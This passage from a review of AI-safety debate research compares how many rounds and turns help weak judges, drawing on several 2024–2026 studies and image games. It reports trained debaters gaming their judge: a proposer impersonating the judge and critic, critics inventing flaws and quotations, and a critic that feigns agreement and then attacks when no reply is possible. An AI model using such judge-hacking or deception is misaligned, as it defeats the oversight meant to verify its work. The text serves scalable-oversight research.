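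The second explanation is that the honest debater chose poor quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, often by overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. Another common fault was repeating quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. The researchers believe that choosing better quotations would stop accuracy from falling with more rounds, but they did not test this. All the debates in their error analysis had three rounds, so it cannot show whether the evidence got worse from one round to the next.

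A separate experiment gives the idea some indirect support. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurately when it saw quotations and arguments together, and least accurately when it saw only arguments. The written arguments therefore seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. If debaters use their best quotations first, later rounds would add mostly argument, and a judge who is easily swayed by argument would do worse. Repeating the sweep with quotations alone could test this. If accuracy then rose with the number of rounds, that would mean the arguments had been misleading the judge.

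Of the 16 human judges in the same project who answered a survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Their debates all had the same length, so nobody knows whether more rounds would have made the judges more accurate.

### One round against three on nine tasks

On QuALITY, a single good quotation can decide a question, leaving little for a rebuttal to add. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks where rebuttals should matter more. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with two possible answers per question. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, the judge had the same information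 as the debaters. The ninth combined text with images.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and the judges in the main experiments ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debates normally had three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Cutting both debate and consultancy to a single round had no significant effect on accuracy. This agrees with the QuALITY sweep for debate but not for consultancy, since consultancy accuracy in that sweep rose with more rounds.

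The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a modest one, such as a gain or loss of three percentage points from the two extra rounds. At 75% accuracy, a difference across the 640 questions in the five sets without hidden information would have to be almost five points to be significant. For a single set of 128 questions, it would have to be almost eleven. These figures treat the short and long debates as independent samples, and a question-by-question comparison could detect somewhat smaller differences.

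Debate also had little effect on accuracy on those five sets. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than when it answered alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with a debate. If three rounds hardly improve on no debate, cutting them to one cannot lower accuracy much. The sets with a hidden text are more informative because debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on them. One round seems to have been enough on those sets.

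Rebuttals may have failed to help on some questions because the judge did not use them. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. The task in these puzzles is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat". In eleven of the twelve debates, the judge had made a logical error. More rounds give a debater more chances to find a flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw, and the judge failed to use the information.

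The researchers call the result on the number of rounds a mildly negative sign for debate. They add that it might change if debaters learn through training to use later rounds to attack what the opponent has just said.

### Removing the rebuttals

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested proposer-critic debate with much newer models on 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with checkable answers. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in the two 2024 sweeps, the critic could choose to agree with the solution or dispute it.

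In the one-round short version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The full version added two more rounds of speeches, for a total of three. In consultancy, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution followed by the proposer's defence of it.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it applies that label. Macro-F1 gives a low score to judges who approve everything. If 74% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

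The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points on a 100-point scale, from adding a critic to each version.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Solution alone → one-round debate | Full consultancy → three-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
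| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. On the programming problems, giving the judge two independent consultants made no significant difference with the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the score with the Qwen3-4B judge, so the benefit of debate did not come simply from having more to read.

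Measuring the effect of the rebuttals requires comparing the short debates directly with the full ones, because the two columns start from different baselines. In the first pairing, macro-F1 was 0.846 with one round and 0.833 with three. In all three pairings where debate helped, the scores for short and full debates were statistically indistinguishable, and the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the solutions.

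The researchers also examined some of the verdicts that changed in the first pairing. In these cases, the judge approved a correct solution after the short debate but rejected it after the full one, even though the critic agreed with the solution. The judge had typically invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and trusted it over the shared view of both debaters. Its instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the score for full debates rose from 0.833 to 0.847, the same as for short ones. The rise could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that longer debates had lost a few correct verdicts through the judge's own mistakes.

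### When the critic's opening is enough

The study proposes that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

The first part compares the critic's macro-F1 with the score the judge gets from the solution alone. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored clearly higher, and judges who heard the critic came within three points of the critic's score. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening. The model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to succeed.

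A further test supports this part of the condition. The researchers kept the transcripts from the first pairing but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The advantage of full debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge scored much higher in consultancy, where there is no critic, while the debate score barely changed.

To test the second part, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% when it saw only the solution, and in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%.

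These two judges checked more often after full debates, in 31% and 53% of cases. The margins of error are 10 to 13 points, so the increase is uncertain for gpt-oss but large for Qwen3-4B. Extra rounds may make a passive judge more careful. The scores did not improve, perhaps because the critics had no better information to offer.

The researchers acknowledge that the condition is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. Both parts were met in three pairings and neither was met in two, so the results cannot show which part matters or whether one alone would be enough for debate to help. The results also cannot rule out a small benefit in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than about three to five points.

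The choice of problems may also explain why one round was enough. A program is correct if it works on every permitted input, so a critic who knows of an input that breaks it can name that input, and the judge can trace the program on it. This is the two-turn debate from complexity theory, where a third turn is needed only when the judge cannot check the objection without help. Theory therefore predicts little gain from rebuttals on problems like these, and the experiment is weak evidence about problems where objections are hard to judge.

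### A five-round study without a curve

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, which should be harder to settle in one exchange. The questions came from three difficult multiple-choice tests and were chosen because two strong models disagreed on them and one was right. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Every debate ran for five rounds, but the study reports judge accuracy only after the last one, so it cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell during the debate.

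It does compare debate with "double consultancy" at a fixed length of five rounds. In double consultancy, the two models also argued for their answers, but neither saw what the other had written. Judges' accuracy averaged 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. Double consultancy did better in eight of the twelve combinations of judge, models and test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests, its lead ranged from 12 to 23 points. Judges apparently gained less from four rounds of replies than from four rounds in which each side improved its own case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that, on very complex questions, the difficulty of keeping track of a long exchange may outweigh its benefits. A one-round debate on the same questions would help to test this. If it matched double consultancy, the replies would be the likely cause of the loss.

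(Without any help, the judges were right only 19.6% of the time. They then had to choose among all the listed options, while the debates narrowed the choice to two, so most of the apparent gain from debate could come from a shorter list.)

One published transcript shows that the first round of a debate can be enough to settle it. The question was which of several values is an intermediate step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7 and gave a full solution in its opening, (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6, the sum of the two threes, but never found a way to reach 24 from it. In later rounds it offered 3 × 7 + 3 instead, and Claude pointed out that this leaves out one of the sevens. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had chosen 6 on its own but picked the right answer after the debate. It mentioned the missing number in its reasons, but a judge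 able to check the calculation in Claude's opening would not have needed the other four rounds.

The cooperative method that the study recommends allows the two models to change their answers, so it isn't debate in the sense used here. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with it. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their shared answer. The judge's accuracy therefore depended mainly on whether the models had agreed on the correct answer.

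### What a level line can hide

In the two 2024 sweeps and the rebuttal test, any improvement came from the first round, and accuracy then stayed roughly level for capable judges. This would happen if debaters and judges made no mistakes and the first round settled every question that debate could settle. It would also happen if later rounds corrected some wrong verdicts and made just as many correct ones wrong, as on the plateau of the repair model.

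In the cooperative discussions that Jiang and colleagues studied, models often changed their answers, but their accuracy changed little. While the two models still disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 21.2% of steps and from the right answer to a wrong one in 24.9%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so its share of right answers fell only from 56.3% before a step to 52.6% after it. Kimi K2 Thinking changed its answer in 35% of steps, for a net gain of under three points. A judge reading a longer debate can also switch answers like this, although debaters with fixed sides cannot.

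When accuracy stays level as rounds are added, experimenters need to count the verdicts that change in each direction to tell whether few changed or whether many corrections and new errors cancelled out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported 94% to 99% agreement between verdicts, so large gains and losses cannot have cancelled out overall. If accuracy is the same after one round and after three, and 6% of verdicts differ, then the extra rounds corrected 3% of verdicts and spoiled 3%. But critics often agreed with the solution, which left little to dispute in later rounds. If this happened in 60 of every 100 debates, and all six changed verdicts were among the other 40, the extra rounds would have changed 15% of the verdicts in dispute.

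The 2024 sweeps report only average accuracy at each length, and it stays about the same as rounds are added. Later rounds may have changed almost no verdicts, in which case shorter debates would save effort without lowering accuracy. Or they may have corrected many verdicts and made about as many others wrong, in which case a judge who kept the corrections and avoided the new mistakes would gain from every added round.

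## Added turns when debaters are optimised to win

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals between prompted models barely changed the judge's verdicts. In a post about the experiment, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training. A prompted debater argues in much the same way whatever the judge decides, but one rewarded for each win learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, including arguments that work only because the judge makes mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking, and an extra turn can either limit it or give the debater another chance to do it.

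Suppose a proposer has two solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and offers whichever the judge rates higher. The ratings in this table are invented.

| What the judge reads | Right solution | Wrong solution | The proposer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | The wrong one |
| The solution and an honest critique | 0.65 | 0.20 | The right one |
| The solution and a critique that invents flaws | 0.10 | 0.20 | The wrong one |
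| The same critique, then a rebuttal | 0.60 | 0.25 | The right one |

The wrong solution is more polished, so the judge prefers it until a critic points out its flaw. But the critic also earns a reward for winning, and if it invents flaws in the right solution, it can undo the gain from critique. A rebuttal helps if the judge can tell a good defence from a bad one, but otherwise it gives another chance to defend a wrong solution.

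Three experiments from 2026 tested the effect of added turns when debaters are optimised to win, using debates of up to four turns. Critiques mostly raised proposer accuracy. Rebuttals had mixed effects, and in the only four-turn debates, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

### Trained debaters with one round or two

Training on longer debates was impractical at first. Anthropic found in its early work that models failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so its 2023 project used opening statements only. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were able to compare two lengths. They trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human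 verdicts, and its confidence in a debater's answer served as that debater's reward. One model learned to debate for a single round and another for two. (The paper calls each round a turn, but both debaters speak in it.)

Judges were equally accurate with both debate lengths. Training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points in the two-round debates, but the gain apparently did not come from debaters learning to rebut each other. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time with two-round debate and 75% with double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other.

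The one-round debates suggest that the benefit came from training against an opponent. With a single round, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, since neither side replies to the other. Even so, in the second half of training the debate models' transcripts led to more accurate verdicts than those of models trained as lone consultants, though the difference was not significant at the final checkpoint. The two-round debaters also came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less. An unsupported claim probably wins less often next to an opponent's quotation, so a debater can learn better habits during training even if the opponent never replies.

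Debaters in these debates were assigned their answers in advance, so training could improve only their arguments. In the 2026 experiments, the proposer wrote its own solution, so the researchers could measure whether winning more debates made its solutions correct more often.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment's researchers feared that on questions that are hard to check, training would make models convincing faster than it made them accurate. To test debate protocols without a full training run each time, they used best-of-N sampling, which does not change the model's weights.

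For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, forming a tree of 50,000 complete three-turn debates. In the main experiments, the judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the proposer's chance of winning.

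They then worked backwards from the ends of the tree. For each critique, they favoured the rebuttals that gave the proposer the best chance. For each solution, they favoured the critiques that gave the proposer the worst chance, taking the rebuttals into account. This left every solution with a single score, and they favoured the solutions that scored highest. Proposer accuracy is the chance that a solution selected in this way is correct. If a is a solution, c a critique, b a rebuttal and J the judge's rating, unlimited selection would find

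max over a, min over c, max over b of J(a, c, b),

or the solution that does best when the critic makes its most damaging attack and the proposer gives its best reply. Dropping the last step gives a two-turn debate, and dropping the last two leaves a proposer optimised directly against the judge.

The selection was much milder than this limit. In best-of-n, one draws n samples and keeps the best, so a solution ranked r-th from the bottom among N has a

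(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

chance of selection. With 50 solutions and n = 1, each has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top one has an 18% chance, and the top five together have 65%. The researchers could set n separately for solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and so see which player's optimisation mattered.

### What the critique and the rebuttal changed

The main experiments used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved sometimes but at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

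Without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often on LiveCodeBench but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. On ARC-AGI-1, the judge was more reliable even without a critic, and selection alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal as a third turn raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean, it made judge hacking worse, lowering the proposer's accuracy while raising its win rate.

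The difference may lie in what the judge could check. The judge could not run Lean and had to decide by reading whether a proof would pass. If the critic said that a proof relied on a lemma that didn't exist, the proposer was told to reply with the lemma's actual name and form, which the judge could not check without a library to consult. In a programming problem, the judge can at least try to trace the code on the critic's example.

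One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. A weak critique tested the formula on several small cases and concluded that it matched them all "accidentally", which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and gave the correct value as 4, which reduced the proposer's chance to zero.

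The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The formula was wrong and the judge reached the right verdict, even though the decisive critique also contained an arithmetic error. Small mistakes within a turn don't always lead to wrong verdicts, but a rebuttal could have exploited this one by showing that the critique's 4 was wrong without mentioning that the formula's 6 was wrong too.

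Other mistakes did hurt the critics. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning, so critics often thought aloud, announcing flaws and then withdrawing them before they found a real one. This gave the judge reason to distrust them. An extra turn lets the proposer point to those false starts, which a critic that could think in private would not have shown.

The critics' instructions may also explain why rebuttals mattered here and not in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In that study, the critic could agree with the solution, and often did. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every solution and could not concede, so correct solutions always faced false objections that a rebuttal could answer.

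### More thinking, more samples or more debate

Longer debates contain more text, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether extra writing alone would produce the gains. In this control, the proposer had no critic but could think for as many tokens as the longest three-turn transcript contained. Its accuracy rose on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. Finding a Lean proof seems to depend more on long private work than on outside objections.

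The control gave the additional text to the proposer, not the judge. A separate test on LiveCodeBench let the judge reason at length before answering, which helped when the judge saw only the solution. But the critique and rebuttal still added information the judge had not worked out itself.

Much of the remaining gain may come from the number of debates rather than their depth. Each solution's score came from a single judge rating in the one-turn version, but combined ratings from 50 debates in the two-turn version and 1,000 in the three-turn version. Averaging many ratings evens out the judge's random mistakes, and a follow-up analysis posted with the results found that this had a large effect. Favouring the strongest critiques and rebuttals added little, except on LiveCodeBench when both were present. A developer who adds one critique and one rebuttal to a single debate would therefore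 probably benefit less than these results suggest.

The original analysis also found no significant overall benefit from optimising the critic, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. Stronger selection did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because it found critiques with a working counterexample. On another question, no critique in the pool had one, and stronger selection lowered proposer accuracy. An optimised critic is limited to the objections it can find, so if they are all bad, selection picks the most persuasive of them.

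The sample of 28 questions is small, so a single LiveCodeBench question that goes from always wrong to always right raises the average by ten points, however many debates the researchers sample on it. They repeated the comparison on 30 randomly selected questions and saw the same general pattern, with a larger gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI-1.

The tree took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500 per question. A fourth turn with 20 alternatives for each rebuttal would add a million calls, or nearly $10,000 per question at the same price per call. The number of calls grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to use this method to test whether the gains level off or reverse after three turns.

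### Training with one, two or three turns

Kenton and colleagues changed the weights of their Gemini model, which allows much stronger optimisation than picking among samples. They trained it on competition-style mathematics problems, with the frozen Flash Lite model as judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, not in debate training.

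They compared debates of one, two and three turns (solution, critique, rebuttal). To detect judge hacking they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts carry no information and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Here are four invented judges, each ruling on 70 right and 30 wrong solutions.

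| Judge | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 68 | 24 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 | 3 | 41% | 0.12 |

When the judge approves everything, its accuracy still looks respectable, but its MCC is 0, which shows that the verdicts have become useless. (The formula gives zero divided by zero in this case, which by convention counts as 0.) The MCC also detects hacking by either side.

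The MCC can change a little even if the judge stays the same, because it depends on the share of solutions that are correct. If the proposer's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, about the range in this experiment, the careful judge's MCC would fall from 0.62 to 0.60. This effect is too small to explain the large drops that Kenton and colleagues saw.

In the one-turn version, the judge's MCC declined steadily while the proposer's reward kept rising, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lack of a later decline matters more than the two-point difference in peaks, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

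In one transcript, the judge accepted a wrong answer from an unopposed proposer. The problem concerns nine numbered letters that a boss adds to a pile during the day. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and by lunch has typed letter 8. The question is how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 would always be typed next, and padded its solution with approving comments from an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after some of the older letters have been typed. A real critic could have pointed out the missed cases in a sentence. By 30% of the way through training, the unopposed proposer impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions.

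### When the third turn helped

Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from a rebuttal with this judge in preliminary tests. The critique already kept the judge's MCC stable, so a third turn had little left to improve.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning before the verdict and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. With this weaker judge, each added turn helped. The MCC declined least with three turns, more with two and most with one, and proposer accuracy followed the same order from best to worst. Proposer accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the standard judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate.

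Training speed could account for part of this difference. Each training example focused on one randomly chosen turn, so about half of the examples improved the solution in a two-turn debate and about a third did in a three-turn debate. In the main experiment, the researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable. A proposer that trains more slowly will also take longer to learn to fool the judge. Plotting the MCC against the proposer's reward instead of training steps would help separate the two effects. Slow learning is less likely to explain the good accuracy reached with the weakened judge and three turns.

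The debaters did not become more honest with more turns. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed the proposer had misread the question. The proposer's rebuttal used capital letters, bold type and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in the three-turn debates than in the two-turn ones. The researchers see this as tentative support for extra turns, though they had hoped both sides would behave better.

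Training created some of the need for rebuttals. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because objecting brought a higher reward. Experiments with critics that are only prompted can therefore underestimate the value of a rebuttal, since those critics raise fewer false objections than trained ones.

All these results depended on limiting the length of each critique and rebuttal. Without limits, critics wrote longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but proposer accuracy stayed stable. The limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Judge hacking therefore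 depends on how much each side can write as well as on the number of turns, and a study that increases both the length and the number of turns cannot show which change mattered.

A better critic might not have solved this. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a frozen model. One critic learned reasonably well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Another, which was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, improved only slowly. More turns cannot help much if the judge is too noisy or inflexible to follow a correct argument.

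### Four turns with the critic speaking last

A smaller experiment with similar aims went one turn further. It trained Qwen3-30B on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The two-turn version had a proposal and a critique, and the four-turn version added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

With the Llama judge, both versions produced higher proposer accuracy than training without a critic, but lower than training on the correct answers. In the four-turn version, judge accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. Proposer accuracy kept rising despite this.

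The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong language, calling correct solutions incomplete or inadequate as proofs. It also learned to exploit the additional turn. In its first critique it agreed that the proposal looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the proposal wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With the stronger Qwen3-30B as judge, rejections of correct proposals also increased, but more slowly and by less.

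A proposer can become more accurate under a harsh judge as long as the judge accepts right proposals more often than wrong ones, but it learns more slowly as the judge gets harsher. Training compared eight attempts at the same problem and encouraged those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts 8% of right proposals and 2% of wrong ones. If four of the eight attempts are right, the judge accepts at least one attempt in only 34% of groups, and the proposer learns nothing from the rest. With acceptance rates of 40% and 10%, the figure would be 91%. If the judge ends up rejecting everything, the proposer stops learning from its verdicts.

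Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they told the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The critic invented errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The curves from the MATH experiment come from a single random seed, so another run of the same training could look different. The researchers saw similar behaviour in other runs but had not analysed them on a larger scale. They had also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems and judge the solutions, and they think this is why the researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect the model learning to work within that limit. The critic's habit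 of agreeing and then attacking is more informative than the exact curves, because the rules of the debate reward it directly.

### Who has the last word

When the sides take turns, the critic speaks last in debates of two or four turns, and the proposer speaks last in debates of three. The last speaker can make a false claim without facing a reply, so adding a turn might change the verdict only because it changes who speaks last.

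Language-model judges seem to favour late speakers. *Debatrix* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 judged competition debates between four teams, it always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, and usually the one that spoke last. The researchers suspect that a team looks more convincing when it has rebutted others and nobody has rebutted it. The debates were between people and had no known right answer, so the result doesn't measure how much this preference would reduce accuracy.

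People can be swayed by the kind of tactics that trained debaters discover. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge six-turn debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so it cannot separate the effect of speaking last from differences between the stories.

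The researchers varied the style of one side's speeches, rewriting them to include padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong, even though both sides had a turn for rebuttal. They tested only one length of debate, so the size of the effect with fewer or more turns is unknown.

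Speaking last cannot fully explain what happened in training, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also spoke last in the two-turn debates, and the standard judge remained reliable for a long time. That critic had only one turn of at most 150 words. The critic in the four-turn MATH debates had more room to write, could use its first turn to make the proposer less wary, and faced a weaker judge. Any of these differences could have mattered.

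Letting both sides write their closing statements at the same time would remove the advantage of the last word. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, debaters spoke simultaneously throughout and appeared to the judge in random order. Judge accuracy was the same after one round as after two. The MATH experiment's researchers suggest either simultaneous closing statements or a penalty for critics whose objections the proposer can show to be false.

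### Weak judges gain more and risk more

A weaker judge can learn more from each turn but is also easier to mislead. For Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, the benefit outweighed the harm, and three turns worked better than two. With four turns, the critic in the MATH experiment ended up able to talk the Llama judge out of accepting correct solutions. The Lean result shows that a rebuttal can also persuade a judge to accept wrong solutions when the judge cannot check the defence. *When Debate Fails* reports that trained agents also learned to exploit the weaker party in a recursive form of debate.

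How well a given depth appears to work also depends on which accuracy is measured. By the end of training, the four-turn MATH debates were a poor way to decide whether a proposal was right, but they had still produced a better proposer. The judge's decline would have gone unnoticed if the experiment had recorded only proposer accuracy, while judge accuracy alone would have suggested that mistakes were accumulating with depth.

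The critic made false claims because they won debates, and it made more of them as training went on. Models of error compounding don't fit this behaviour, because they assume that each step carries a fixed risk of an accidental mistake. Here the per-step error depended on the reward, the judge and whether anyone could reply. A debate between prompted models may have a low error rate at every turn and still become unreliable at the same depth once its debaters have been trained to win.

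## Image games that vary the number of turns

Image games let experimenters control how often debaters make mistakes, which they cannot do with language models. The debaters choose which small pieces of a picture to show a judge, and there are few enough choices for a computer to work out the best one. Experimenters can therefore make both debaters play perfectly, or badly by a known amount, and change the number of turns separately.

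A drawback of image games is that debaters who only show evidence cannot misstate a fact or misread a reply, so they err mostly by choosing the wrong evidence.

### The 2018 pixel game

Irving and colleagues built the first of these games from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater claims the correct label and the other a wrong one. Each debater reveals one pixel per turn, so the judge sees four pixels after two rounds or six after three. The judge is a small neural network that sees only these pixels and picks whichever of the two labels it rates as more likely.

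The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels before the debates and then left it unchanged. The debaters needed no training, because a search program tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change label | Debate, liar commits to a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game the digit was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, and the honest debater answered with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. Liars did best when they claimed an 8 or a 9. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have to point to a gap where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules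 allowed only pixels that were part of a stroke.

Much of the improvement depends on making the liar commit to one wrong label at the start. With four pixels, debate adds 37 points under that rule, but 11.5 points if any wrong guess by the judge counts as a win for the liar. A liar who can change labels can switch to whatever the pixels shown so far resemble.

Commitment also reduces the advantage of moving second, which in these games means moving last. Without commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of four-pixel games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% with commitment. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating such a gap as a warning sign, because in their model a debate whose outcome depends heavily on the order of play is probably far from the truth.

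Even small mistakes by the search program affected the results. To find the liar's best label, the researchers played a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, so the liar had nine chances to benefit from a mistake. Averaging three searches for each label to reduce the noise raised the honest debater's win rate by 1.4 percentage points with four pixels and 1.2 with six.

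### More turns also meant more pixels

The judge was more accurate in the six-pixel games than in the four-pixel games, but it also saw 50% more pixels. Without debate, two extra random pixels raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Two extra debated pixels raised it by 3.7 points if the liar committed and by 14.7 points if the liar did not.

Subtracting the random-pixel score leaves it unclear whether the third round helped. Debate's advantage over random pixels shrinks from 37.0 to 29.5 points in the longer game with commitment, but grows from 11.5 to 15.0 points without it. The shrinkage may only reflect a ceiling, since a judge that is already right 85% of the time has little room to improve. The two lengths also had separately trained judges. Isolating the effect of turns would require showing the judge the same amount of evidence in both games.

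### Four cells in two turns or four

A 2026 version of the experiment does this. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge exactly four of them. In the two-turn game, the first debater names what the image shows and reveals two cells, and the second debater answers with two more. In the four-turn game, they alternate, one cell at a time. Each debater reveals two cells and the second moves last in both games, so the longer game only gives them more chances to react to each other. (In rounds, the comparison is between one and two.)

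The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each set also had a "whitened" version, processed so that a simple linear classifier could do no better than chance. All the sets have ten classes.

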